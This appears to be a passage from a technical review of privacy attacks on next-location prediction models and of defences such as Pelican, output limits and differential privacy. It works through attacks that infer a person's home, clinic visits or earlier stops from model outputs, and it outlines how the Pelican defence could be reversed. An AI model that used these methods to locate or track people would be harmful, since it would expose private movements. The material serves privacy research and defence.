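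The paper's main text says that trips with more check-ins were easier to identify, but its figure captions say the opposite. The captions are consistent with the paper's separate finding that longer trips are harder to identify.

These results are compatible because the attacks test for different things. An extraction attack succeeds if the model gives the right answer the highest probability. Someone who moves between only three places has 27 possible sequences of three stops, compared with 8,000 for someone who moves between 20, so far fewer plausible routes compete with the right one.

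A membership inference attack depends on how much the score changes when the record is in the training data. Here are some made-up confidences for three places Nadia goes to, with the change in log(p/(1 − p)), the scale used by the likelihood-ratio attack:

| Place | Trained with her visits | Trained without them | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy station | 40% | 38% | 0.1 |
| Small clinic | 5% | 1% | 1.7 |
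| Home | 60% | 2% | 4.3 |

An attacker can easily predict the station but would struggle to confirm that her visits there were in the training data. One looking for her most likely destination would miss the clinic, but one who already suspected that visit could test for it more easily. Her home is exposed to both attacks because she goes there constantly and few other people do. Someone with a strict routine in an unusual place may therefore be more exposed than a typical commuter or an adventurous traveller.

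The studies also cover different people. Everyone in the audit had at least five days of nearly complete data, so a routiner was someone with a full record of repetitive movement. In the check-in data, a person with few records may have just used the app less. The audit excluded such people, so the finding that they are more exposed to membership inference doesn't contradict the finding about routines.

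Measured memorisation also depends on the reference used for comparison. Ghosh and colleagues added three strings to their training data at different frequencies. Using a fixed threshold, they found that the model memorised the most frequent string first. The order reversed when they used a counterfactual test, which compares the model with one that had not trained on the string. The most frequent string shared more of its structure with the rest of the data, so it was easier to predict without memorisation. The audit's look-alikes adjust for a person's pattern of movement but not for how predictable their particular places are. A counterfactual test might therefore show a smaller difference between routiners and scouters.

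Even attacks with the same aim can identify different people as being at risk. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three membership inference attacks on an image classifier at the same false-positive rate and found that they identified largely different training images. Repeating one attack with different random seeds also changed the results considerably.

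This is a problem for the audit's suggestion that developers add extra noise or other protection for the people a model is most likely to memorise. A list based on the audit's scores would probably include people who go home at six every evening, but it could easily leave out someone whose only sensitive record is one visit to a little-used clinic.

### Does memorisation come from overfitting?

Developers can't prevent memorisation just by stopping training before a model overfits. A model overfits when further training improves its predictions on the training data but makes them worse on new data, and memorisation starts much earlier. Carlini and colleagues found that a canary was already eight times as likely as a random alternative after one pass through the data. In another test, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the model made its best predictions on new text.

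Ghosh and colleagues suggest why stopping training at the right time isn't enough to prevent memorisation. The model starts to memorise different strings at different points in training, and it has already passed many of these points by the time it performs best overall. In one of their artificial languages, it had memorised nearly every training string by then.

Tests on next-location models are partly consistent with this. Three of the four attacks by Cai and colleagues kept improving as the model trained for longer, but extraction of the most visited place peaked when the model's performance levelled off.

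Kouam and colleagues found strong memorisation in models trained with early stopping and, for the simple LSTM, mild weight decay. The LSTM's training and validation errors were still falling together, so they describe it as underfitted. However, they split the data by time, so the validation data probably contained later movements of the same people. Falling errors would then show only that the model had learned those people's habits. In Japan, the large gap between training trajectories and look-alikes suggests that the model didn't work for other people. It may have overfitted to the people in its training data in a way that the validation test couldn't detect.

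Cai and colleagues tested stronger versions of both measures on GETNext with the Foursquare data. They stopped training after five passes instead of the usual 200, or used weight decay of 0.01 or 0.03, at least 1,000 times the LSTM's setting in the audit. Both measures protected well against route extraction, though that attack's first guess had been right less than 8% of the time. Neither protected against membership inference for places, and both were less effective than the defences based on differential privacy against extraction of the most visited place.

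Carlini and colleagues found that weight decay had no effect on a canary's exposure in language models, even when it reduced overfitting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made no significant difference, and neither did rounding the finished model's parameters to 8 bits each.

Ghosh and colleagues had more success with a method that temporarily removes strings from training once the model predicts them well, and brings them back if its predictions get worse. This reduced memorisation, and the models did as well or better on new strings. They didn't test it on location data. In a next-location model, the method would probably remove Nadia's nights at home early, which could help people with strong routines. Her clinic visit would stay in the training data longer because it would be harder to predict.

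## What do confidence scores reveal, and does restricting the output help?

Confidence scores can reveal where someone has just been. In a 2021 study of students' movements, an attacker who knew a student's current location and could query that student's personal model identified an earlier stop about 78% of the time, given three guesses. Hiding or altering the scores should weaken most known attacks, but researchers have hardly tested this on next-location models. Pelican, a defence that alters the scores, has been tested only against an attacker who did not try to get round it.

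### Working back to an earlier stop

In *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen studied apps that give every user a personal model. Each phone downloads a general model and trains it further on its owner's movement data, which never leaves the phone. The company can query the finished model and see its confidence score for every location. The attacker is the company, which runs the service honestly for its users but tries to learn private information about them.

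The models predict the next location from the last two visits. For each visit, the input gives the location, the start time, the length of stay and the day of the week. To find out where Nadia was before a visit to the pharmacy, the company uses model inversion, as described earlier. For each possible previous stop, it multiplies the model's confidence in the pharmacy by the prior, which is how likely she was to be at that stop in the first place, and picks the stop with the highest product:

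$$\hat{l} = \arg\max_{l}\; p(l)\, f(\text{pharmacy} \mid l, \text{other inputs})$$

Here p(l) is the prior for stop l, and f is the model's confidence in the pharmacy if l was the previous stop. With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Possible previous stop | Prior | Confidence in the pharmacy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 5% | 30% | 0.015 |
| Gym | 30% | 4% | 0.012 |
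| Library | 10% | 5% | 0.005 |

The clinic comes out ahead, although Nadia goes to the gym six times as often.

Atrey and colleagues tested three attackers, who differ in what they know about the two earlier visits:

| Attacker | Knows | Wants to find |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Current location and the visit before last | Last stop |
| A2 | Current location and the last visit | Stop before last |
| A3 | Current location only | Either earlier stop |

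A brute-force search is slow because the attacker has to guess when the unknown visit began, how long it lasted and where it was. The study used half-hour slots for start times, ten-minute steps for lengths of up to four hours, and about 150 buildings. That makes about 172,800 combinations for one visit (48 × 24 × 150), even if the attacker knows the day.

Timing rules out most of the possible combinations. People carry their phones all day, so one visit starts roughly when the previous one ends. If attacker A1 knows when the visit before last began and how long it lasted, A1 can calculate when the last visit began. A1 can also run a few trial queries and discard any building whose confidence never reaches 1%. If 60 buildings remain, A1 has only 1,440 combinations to try.

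### Results on a university campus

Atrey and colleagues used WiFi records from September to November 2019 for 300 students living on campus. They trained a general LSTM on the records of 200 students, then made personal models for the other 100 by adding a layer to the general model and training only that layer. The personal models ranked the correct next building first 61% of the time, compared with 53% for the general model.

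| Search method | Right building in first three guesses | Time to attack 100 students |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 79.6% | 82.18 hours |
| Using timing | 77.6% | 0.68 hours |
| Gradient descent | Under 16% | 6.27 hours |

Gradient descent starts with a made-up visit and adjusts it in small steps to raise the model's confidence in the known location. This suits continuous quantities better than a list of buildings, which has no intermediate values.

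The attacker doesn't need an exact prior. A prior that gave 75% probability to a student's most likely building and spread the rest evenly over the others lowered the success rate by only 5–10%, and so did a prior estimated from the model's own outputs. The attack was clearly worse without any prior.

The attack worked best on the most accurate models, with the correlation of 0.80 for buildings mentioned earlier. That correlation may be less reliable than it looks. The paper reports a 2.9% probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance (the p-value), which matches a calculation from only seven data points. With 100 students, the probability would be close to zero. The calculation therefore probably used averages for groups of students, which tend to correlate more strongly than individual results. For individual WiFi access points, the correlation nearly vanished and the attack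 did worse overall, since it had 2,956 locations to choose from.

It is hard to say how much of the 78% came from the personal models. The three attackers did about equally well, so knowing one of the two earlier visits in full made little difference. This suggests that many correct guesses were places the student visited often. Someone who knew a student's habits could name their three most visited buildings without querying the model, but Atrey and colleagues don't report how often those guesses would have been right. Another useful control would be to run the same attack on the general model, which was not trained on data from the 100 students.

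### Pelican

The defence in the same paper, Pelican, changes the confidence scores after training. It divides every logit by a small number T, known as the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z is a place's logit and p its confidence score. At a temperature of 1, the scores are unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits and pushes the highest score towards 1 and the rest towards 0. With three places, the scores to four decimal places are:

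| Place | Logit | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 3 | 0.7054 | 1.0000 |
| Library | 2 | 0.2595 | 0.0000 |
| Gym | 0 | 0.0351 | 0.0000 |

The user chooses the temperature and keeps it secret from the company. The order of the places stays the same, so the app can still make the same recommendations. In the pharmacy example, the attack relied on a difference between confidences of 30% and 4%. If the pharmacy was not the model's top prediction after either the clinic or the gym, both scores would now be close to zero.

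Atrey and colleagues report that Pelican reduced leakage by 46–54%, depending on how they personalised the models and how many guesses the attacker made. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 75%, is the best case. Leakage fell as they lowered the temperature, then levelled off. With Pelican in place, an attacker allowed five guesses was right less than 40% of the time.

These figures come from rerunning the original attack, with attacker A1 and the true priors, on the altered scores. The attack didn't account for the scaling, which probably made it weaker than guessing from the prior alone. When a score is zero, multiplying it by the prior still gives zero, so the attack can no longer rank a student's dormitory above a building they have never entered. An attacker who noticed that the scores had become useless could instead guess the student's five most visited buildings, which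 very likely account for more than 40% of their stops.

### Can an attacker undo the scaling?

An attacker who sees the scores precisely enough can recover the original gaps between logits, because

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

In the example at T = 0.1, the library's score is about 0.000045 and the gym's is about 0.00000000000009, rather than exactly zero. The logarithms of their ratios to the clinic's score are −10 and −30. Multiplying these by 0.1 gives the original gaps, −1 and −3, which are all the attacker needs to recalculate the original scores.

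The attacker doesn't know the temperature but can estimate it, because it is a single number. They could try different values until the model's average confidence in its top place was about 61%, since that is how often a typical personal model in the campus study was right. Even without the temperature, the attacker can tell from the gaps of 10 and 30 that the gym was three times as far behind the clinic as the library was.

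Pelican's protection therefore seems to depend on rounding. Computers usually store scores in a format that keeps several significant digits even for very small numbers. In the common 32-bit format, a score becomes zero only when the place's logit is more than about 103 × T below the highest one. That gap is about 10 at T = 0.1, so many places would keep a usable score, but it is only about 0.1 at T = 0.001.

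But rounding several places' scores to zero also stops the app from ranking them. Atrey and colleagues accept that accuracy is unaffected only if the app stores scores with "appropriate precision". Scores precise enough to rank the places are generally also precise enough to recover the gaps between their logits. A developer could avoid this by sending only the ranking, but then the temperature would no longer matter.

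No one seems to have published an attack that reverses Pelican's scaling. The closest discussion is in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), which studies models trained to copy other models. It notes that an attacker who sees temperature-scaled logits can recover the original logits by multiplying by the temperature, so scaling "cannot make attacks harder" in that setting. Reversing the scaling is easier there than in Pelican's case because the attacker knows the temperature and sees logits instead of probabilities.

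Most privacy tests of temperature have raised it, which makes the scores more alike instead of more extreme:

- *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that higher temperatures made membership inference less accurate on image classifiers.
- *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) found that a temperature of 10 had no effect on an attack that used an image classifier's three highest scores.
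- *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that temperatures of 1.1 to 1.2 lowered an attack's AUC only from 0.850 to 0.831, and calls this "a false sense of security".
- *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that a temperature of 1.5 cut the AUC by 8.8% but made the model's text repetitive and incoherent.

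According to both 2026 papers, the effect is weak because the scaling applies uniformly and so largely preserves the comparisons that the attack relies on.

Very low temperatures have been studied more in research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model go wrong. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a temperature far below 1 can disrupt an attacker's search for such inputs, but, as its title suggests, the resulting robustness can be illusory. Pelican should be tested similarly against an attacker who knows how it works.

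### Returning less information

A company can also limit what it returns or who can ask. The table summarises how five such limits should affect the known attacks.

| Limit | What the attacker loses | What should still work | Tested on next-location models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top few places | Scores, and all lower-ranked places | Counting how often a place appears | No |
| Only one place | The runners-up as well | Majority votes | Only for finding the most visited place |
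| Noise in the scores | Exact scores | Averaging over many queries | No |
| A cap on queries | Large searches | Attacks that need 100 queries or fewer | Yes, for three attacks |
| No queries about other users | Access to the target's user ID | Attacks by insiders, or using known places as input | No |

### Ranked lists and single suggestions

Showing only a short list of recommendations hinders membership inference more than other attacks. To test whether Nadia has been to the clinic, the attack by Cai and colleagues needs the model's confidence score for the clinic. If the clinic ranks fortieth and the app shows five places, the attacker can't see that score. They could instead count how many of their 100 queries put the clinic on the list, but for a rarely visited place that count may always be zero.

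The same problem affects score-based attacks in general. *SeqMIA* (2024) describes a membership inference attack that can't run on labels alone, and suggests returning only labels as a defence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), the source of the likelihood-ratio attack, recommends a version of the score that is more stable when the model's confidence is very high, but that version requires the full list of confidences.

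Finding someone's most visited place is much harder to prevent. In the earlier example of three queries from random starting places, lists of two places would have shown home three times, the gym twice and the café once. Cai and colleagues found that, for the attacker's first guess, counting votes from only the top predictions worked about as well as averaging scores, so returning a single place would do little to hide a person's most visited one. Cai and colleagues leave other attacks that use only labels to future work.

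The route attack would lose the probabilities it uses to compare unfinished routes, but the attacker could still follow the top suggestion at each step. Starting from Nadia's home, this would give the gym, the café and the clinic, which was her real route in the earlier example. However, the attacker would get only one guess at the route and would not know how likely it was to be right.

Inversion could also work when the model returns only its top suggestion, though no one appears to have tested this. The attacker could enter the clinic as Nadia's previous stop with each of the 24 possible lengths of stay, and count how often the model suggested the pharmacy. If it did so 15 times for the clinic and twice for the gym, those counts would roughly replace the missing confidence scores.

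Returning only one place would also make the app much less useful. Cai and colleagues report that GETNext's top ten predictions included the right place 71% of the time on the Foursquare data and 48% on Gowalla, two to three times as often as its top prediction was right.

### Attacks on other recommenders that use only lists

Research on other recommenders shows that ranked lists can reveal whether a company trained on someone's data. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, used ratings to build a numerical description of each item. They averaged the descriptions of the items a person had chosen, did the same for the items the system recommended, and trained a classifier on the difference. The classifier's best AUC was 0.987, for a music recommender.

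That result overstates the danger because the test had the flaw described earlier. Its non-members were new users, who received only the most popular items. Zhang, Ren and colleagues also tried showing new users a random selection from a larger set of popular items. When each selection contained a tenth of that set, the attack's performance fell by more than 12%, 33% or 41%, depending on the recommender.

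A later attack doesn't depend on new users receiving only popular items. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* describes an attacker who makes two queries for each target, one with the person's history and attributes and one with only attributes such as age and occupation. The attacker then calculates:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{distance from the normal list to the person's history}}{\text{distance from the normal list to the attributes-only list}}$$

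If ρ is below 1, the normal recommendations are closer to the person's history than to what the system would suggest to anyone with those attributes, so the attacker labels the person a member. Using differential privacy in the recommender gave some protection, but the attack remained effective. The attacker must already know the person's history, so in a location app they would not learn of any new places.

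Shortening the recommendation list helps to some extent. The survey by He and colleagues reports that lists of ten items or fewer often give a weak signal for one type of membership attack, while longer lists make the attack more accurate.

An attacker may be able to recover the scores by copying the model. In an attack described by He and colleagues, the attacker sends many queries to a recommender that works from sequences of past choices, and trains an imitation to return the same items in the same order. The attacker can then read all the imitation's scores and use them for membership inference. The attack can use made-up histories instead of real user data, but it is then less effective.

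Copying recommenders in this way is an active area of research. *LLM4MEA* (2025) uses a large language model to produce the made-up histories. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier attacks wasted information by ignoring item positions in the list, and reports better results than existing methods. For recommenders built on language models, *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that trains a reference model from the target and uses its confidence, loss and internal numbers to identify members.

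It is unclear how well a copy of a next-location model would reproduce the original's predictions for one person. An attacker may need far fewer queries to learn where people generally go after the gym than to learn one person's habits. An attacker who only wants to know that person's favourite place doesn't need a copy.

### Noise and query limits

Adding random noise to the scores is a weak defence against attacks that average many answers. If a company adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit, averaging 50 queries reduces that standard deviation to about 0.14. In the earlier example, home was 1.13 ahead of the next place, so the attacker would still find it easily.

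Reusing the same noise for repeated queries wouldn't solve this, because the attacker starts from a different place each time. The company could instead fix the noise for each pair of user and place, so that Nadia's home always scored a little too low. Averaging would not remove that noise, but Nadia would get worse recommendations.

Other researchers have trained a second network to disturb or smooth a model's scores. Atrey and colleagues considered this less practical for phones because it requires extra computing. The closest test on location data is the one described earlier, in which phones added noise to the predictions they shared with other users. The noise made one attack considerably less effective and reduced accuracy only slightly, but the attacker saw predictions on a fixed public dataset and could not choose the queries.

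A cap on queries stops only attacks that need many queries. At 50 queries a day, the brute-force inversion with 172,800 combinations would take over nine years, but the search with 1,440 would take 29 days. The two extraction attacks by Cai and colleagues and their membership test for places still worked with few queries, so a cap would do little to stop them. Copying a whole model would probably take many more, so a cap may be most useful against that.

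### Refusing queries about other people

All four attacks by Cai and colleagues submit queries under the target's user ID. A company could stop outsiders from using them by answering queries about Nadia only when she is logged in. This limit wouldn't reduce accuracy and seems the most effective of the five. It wouldn't stop a partner who can unlock her phone, and the company would have to stop giving advertisers the kind of access the attacks require.

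Requiring users to log in doesn't help if the model has no user IDs. The simple LSTM in the audit by Kouam and colleagues takes only a series of places as input, so an attacker could log in to their own account and run the earlier workplace test, which starts from a made-up night at Nadia's address. An app could use only the locations it has recorded for that account, but the attacker might then fake their phone's position.

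None of these limits protects against someone who has the model itself. An employee with a copy can read the original logits, run unlimited queries and enter any user ID. The limits also fail against the company in the study by Atrey and colleagues if it runs the personal models on its own servers, unless the defence is part of the model it receives. Pelican builds the temperature into the model for this reason, but a company that could inspect the model's parameters could find the temperature and remove it.

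## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost?

Published losses range from about a fifth of a model's accuracy to nearly all of it. Cai and colleagues report the largest loss. Their most accurate recommender had the right place in its top ten 71% of the time without differential privacy and 4.97% of the time with it. The smallest loss was in a simpler model with about twelve times as much data, whose accuracy fell from 29.5% to 24% under a stronger privacy guarantee. Most of the difference probably comes from the amount of data and how much information about individuals each model has to store.

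### Training with noise

Both experiments used DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It limits how far any one training example can move the model, then adds enough noise to hide a movement of that size. Each step works like this:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 5, a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4).
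3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
4. Divide by the batch size B and update the model.
5. Record the privacy spent, and stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

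where gᵢ is the gradient for example i, η is the learning rate and σ is the noise multiplier. If Nadia's Tuesday trip is one example, it can shift the total by at most C.

The noise can easily be much larger than the useful signal. For a model with a million parameters, a batch of 32 and σ = 0.76, the clipped gradients have a combined length of at most 32C, while the noise has a length of about 760C. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out, but the model needs many steps or large batches for this to help.

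### Adding up the privacy spent

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) sets out the standard analysis, which treats each step as a game. An attacker sees one noisy update and tries to tell which of two datasets that differ by one individual produced it. The analyst works out a guarantee for each step, then combines them. The paper offers a corrected version of this analysis. It also distinguishes a variant of DP-SGD that divides by the number of examples drawn, which can change when someone's data is added.

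The simplest way to combine steps is to add up their values of ε, but this greatly overstates the leak. Nadia's trip is absent from most batches, and random noise accumulates more slowly than a simple sum suggests. Programs called privacy accountants take both effects into account. For many steps with small batches, a good approximation is

$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right)}$$

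where q is the chance that a given example is in a batch and T is the number of steps. The whole training run then reveals about as much about one example as a single noisy release with a noise multiplier of 1/μ.

There is no agreed upper limit on ε. *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes values up to 1 as strong and values up to 10 as realistic.

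### The collapse of GETNext

Cai and colleagues trained GETNext on the Foursquare data with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 0.001, which produced the fall from 71% to 4.97%. Ten random guesses among 4,556 places would include the right one 0.2% of the time, so the model had learned something, though perhaps little more than which places are popular. Cai and colleagues don't report how well a fixed list of the ten busiest places would do, so we can't rule this out.

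They attribute the loss partly to the model having to choose among more than 4,000 places. They also note that the same recent stops can lead to different destinations for different people, so the model has to learn each user's habits from a small amount of data.

The amount of data per place and per person seems to matter more than the number of places. The training portion of the Foursquare data had only about 11 check-ins for each place and 48 for each user. The number of places can't be the whole explanation, because language models choose among far more words than there are places, and Google has trained one, VaultGemma, with differential privacy.

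The noise level needs a closer look. Cai and colleagues print this formula:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln 1250}}{5} \approx 0.76$$

This is the classical formula for one noisy release, and its proof covers only ε below 1. The description of the defence includes no method for adding up the privacy loss over many steps, so the formula alone doesn't justify the stated guarantee.

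The stated ε may still be about right, because the low chance of selecting a given trajectory at each step almost exactly offsets the large number of steps. The default training makes 200 passes through 14,160 trajectories in batches of 32. That is about 88,500 steps, each with a 0.23% chance of including a given trajectory. If the private model used these settings and sampled its batches at random, μ is about 1.47. At δ = 0.001, this corresponds to an ε of between 5 and 6 for one trajectory, depending on the privacy accountant.

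The δ of 0.001 is a weaker point. It is about one divided by the number of users (1,070), but about 18 times one divided by the number of trajectories (17,700). A program that published each training trajectory in full with probability 0.001 would satisfy differential privacy with this δ, and it would publish about 14 of them. Buchholz and colleagues follow the usual advice to set δ to 1/n^1.1, where n is the number of training examples. Under that rule, δ would be about 0.00003 here, and the same training run would have an ε of roughly 7.

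GETNext may also leak private information in a way that DP-SGD doesn't prevent, because its map of people's movements is built from the training trajectories. Adding noise to the gradients doesn't hide one person's contribution to that map, and Cai and colleagues don't mention protecting the map separately.

### One trip or a whole history?

The guarantee calculated above covers a single trajectory, but users in this dataset have about 16.5 trajectories each. By the basic rule for groups of records, an ε of 5 per trajectory becomes about 83 per user. The allowance δ also grows, and here it passes 1, so the guarantee no longer limits what an attacker could learn about a user. An attacker might struggle to confirm Nadia's trip to the clinic on a particular Tuesday but still learn that she goes there every week.

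User-level differential privacy protects all of one person's data as a single unit. DP-FedAvg can provide it, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes this method as a variant of DP-SGD. It follows federated averaging, but the developer clips each user's total change to the model and adds noise to the average. It works in a data centre as well as on phones. A developer could instead train with a very small ε per record and use the group rule to extend the guarantee to all of a user's records, but *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that clipping by user usually gives better accuracy.

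User-level protection puts a hard limit on what a shared model can remember about Nadia. Suppose that a model trained without her data would put her home in her top ten 0.2% of the time, as random guessing would. The definition of differential privacy then limits how often a model trained with her data can do so:

| User-level ε | Highest possible chance that her home is in her top ten (plus δ) |
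|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 33% |

Better training can't remove this limit, because a model that learned to predict her home reliably from her training data would break the guarantee. But the limit applies only to what the model learns from that data. If her phone sends her recent visits with each query, the model can use them freely, since the guarantee doesn't cover a query's input.

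### A model built for user-level privacy

*Differentially private learned models for location services* (Ahuja, 2022) describes a model of this kind, Private Location Prediction (PLP). The work first appeared in 2020 as *Differentially-Private Next-Location Prediction with Neural Networks*.

PLP learns a list of 50 numbers for each place, and places that people visit close together in time end up with similar lists. To suggest a destination, the app averages the lists for the user's recent check-ins and finds the places whose lists are most similar to that average. The model has no parameters specific to any user, so someone can download it and run it privately on their own history.

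For each pair of nearby visits, PLP's training compares the true neighbour with only 16 random places instead of all 5,069. This helps PLP cope with noise by keeping the gradients short, so clipping removes less of the signal. PLP draws the 16 places uniformly because drawing them by popularity would reveal information about people's visits.

The second feature is grouping. In a typical setting, PLP selects about 264 of the 4,402 training users at each step and puts them into groups of four. The model trains on each group's combined data, and PLP clips the resulting change before adding noise. Each user is in only one group, so one person can still shift the total by at most C. Splitting a user's data between two groups would double that limit and require four times the noise variance. Ahuja tried this and found no benefit.

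Here are the two experiments side by side:

| | GETNext | PLP |
|---|---|---|
| Foursquare data from | New York | Tokyo |
| Users | 1,070 | 4,602 |
| Places | 4,556 | 5,069 |
| Check-ins | 63,648 | 739,828 |
| Unit of privacy | One data point, probably a trajectory | Everything from one user |
| ε | 5 | 0.5 to 4 |
| δ | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Top-10 accuracy without DP | 71% | 29.5% |
| Top-10 accuracy with DP | 4.97% | Up to 24% |

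PLP lost about 19% of its accuracy at best, compared with 93% for GETNext. PLP's larger dataset must have helped, as it had more than four times as many people and nearly three times as many check-ins per person. PLP also did better than ordinary DP-SGD applied to the same model with user-level protection.

But PLP had much less accuracy to lose. Ahuja tested it on 100 people who were not in its training data, so even the version without noise had learned nothing about them. GETNext was tested on people who were in its training data, and many of its correct answers were probably places it associated with their IDs. The 24% is also the best result from many settings, and some of it may come from suggesting Tokyo's busiest places. Ahuja calls personalised models with user-level privacy a fundamentally harder problem and leaves them to future work.

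### Adding noise to the check-ins

Developers who don't want to hold accurate check-ins at all can use local differential privacy, in which each phone alters its data before sending it. In the simplest method, randomised response, the phone sends the true place with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + m - 1}$$

and otherwise sends one of the other m − 1 places at random. With 4,556 places and ε = 5, only about 3% of the reported check-ins would be true. Even to make half of them true, ε would have to be about 8.4. This is the cost of protecting one check-in, and protecting 60 of them at the same total ε would need far more noise.

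Coarser reports work much better. If the phone sent one of 20 districts instead, 89% of reports would be true at ε = 5. A model could learn from them that people go from Nadia's district to the centre in the morning, though not which café they choose. Methods that favour nearby places when they alter a location, such as the one Zheng and colleagues tested, also keep more useful information, though their ε isn't comparable with these figures.

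Adding noise can reduce accuracy only slightly when the task is to predict totals. Arcolezi (2022) forecast headcounts with four types of recurrent network, adding noise either to the gradients or to each sample before training. With either method, performance was within 3% of that of networks trained without noise. A headcount combines many people's movements, so one person makes little difference to it. A next-location model has to predict what one person will do, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would perform with added noise.

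### Training on synthetic trips

A developer could also train a generator with differential privacy, use it to produce synthetic trips, and train the recommender on those. Anything computed from the output of a differentially private process keeps the same guarantee, so the developer could train any number of recommenders on the synthetic trips without further loss of privacy.

*In Search of Lost Utility* (2020) describes an early generator of this kind, DP-Loc. DP-Loc trains two models with DP-SGD, one to start a trip and one to choose each next step given the destination. The paper treats user-level and trajectory-level privacy as equivalent, which is correct only if each person contributes one trip. *HRNet* (2024) describes a generator that represents movement at several levels of detail.

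Buchholz and colleagues measured how much accuracy three kinds of deep generator lose under differential privacy. A diffusion model turns random noise into a trip in many small steps. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses real trips into short codes and learns to turn random codes into trips. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network, the discriminator, to distinguish real trips from synthetic ones, and another, the generator, to produce trips that the discriminator classifies as real.

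They trained the generators on 80% of each of two datasets, one with about 1.56 million taxi trips in Porto and the other, GeoLife, with 69,504 trips by 182 people in Beijing. They compared 3,000 synthetic trips with 3,000 real ones on eleven measures. The table shows one measure, the overlap between the busiest areas in the real and synthetic data, where 1 is a perfect match. PrivTrace is an older type of generator based on Markov chains.

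| Generator | Porto, no DP | Porto, ε = 10 | GeoLife, no DP | GeoLife, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.896 | 0.833 | 0.826 | 0.262 |
| VAE | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.779 | 0.564 |
| GAN | 0.802 | 0.822 | 0.660 | 0.702 |
| PrivTrace | – | 0.671 | – | 0.793 |

With differential privacy, the diffusion model kept most of its accuracy on Porto but lost most of it on GeoLife, a dataset less than a twentieth the size. Even on Porto, the synthetic trips reproduced the general shape of the city but not the details of the road network. Training also took five to ten times as long. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that formal guarantees are currently feasible only with large datasets and for limited uses, such as rough density maps.

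Raising ε from 5 to 50 increased the diffusion model's overlap on GeoLife from 0.08 to 0.635, but the overlap on Porto stayed at about 0.83 throughout. A larger ε means less noise, so if noise had caused the loss on Porto, the overlap there should have risen too. Clipping or other changes to the training may be responsible instead.

The GAN appears to be the best of the deep generators with privacy, but its guarantee is doubtful. Buchholz and colleagues clipped and added noise to the generator's gradients but trained the discriminator normally, arguing that this is safe because nobody releases the discriminator. However, the generator doesn't train directly on real trips, so clipping its gradients limits only the influence of each synthetic trip. One real trip can still alter the discriminator and, through it, every gradient the generator receives, which is why the usual design protects the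 discriminator. The GAN's scores therefore probably don't show how much accuracy would be lost under a guarantee at ε = 10.

The guarantee also covers each trip rather than each person. GeoLife has about 380 trips per person, so an ε of 10 per trip becomes about 3,800 per person under the basic group privacy rule.

Buchholz and colleagues didn't train a next-location model on the synthetic trips, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. Such a model could learn that people often go from the gym to a café. But the synthetic trips don't belong to real users, so the model would have to get Nadia's own habits from her queries, as PLP does.

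### Would a better setup help?

Larger batches are probably the easiest improvement. In the GETNext experiment, raising the batch size from 32 to 1,024 would require a σ of about 2.7 for the same guarantee and number of passes through the data. Each averaged gradient would contain about one-ninth as much noise, but training would take 1/32 as many steps.

Pretraining on public data can also help, because it leaves less to learn in the private stage. DOPE-SGD, a version of DP-SGD that uses public examples throughout training, reached 75.1% accuracy on a standard set of small images at ε = 2 with only 2,000 public images, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier method. There are fewer opportunities to use public data for location models, because models with a fixed list of places transfer badly between cities. A model could still learn from public maps where places are and what kind of places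 they are before it trains on anyone's movements. *Private Next Location Prediction using Transformers* (2025) applies differential privacy to transformers, a newer type of model.

Cai and colleagues' results suggest that GETNext tolerates noisy training better when it starts from a good model. They first trained it normally on data with people's most common places masked, then used DP-SGD only to fine-tune it, and accuracy fell by only about 10%. This protects much less than full DP-SGD, because the first stage used everyone's remaining check-ins without noise.

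Even if average accuracy improves, some people could still get poor recommendations. In tests on image and text classifiers, DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more for under-represented groups than for others. The same would probably happen with rarely visited places, such as a small clinic, because the added noise can easily outweigh a handful of clipped gradients. These places would then disappear from the recommendations long before busy ones, such as a central station.

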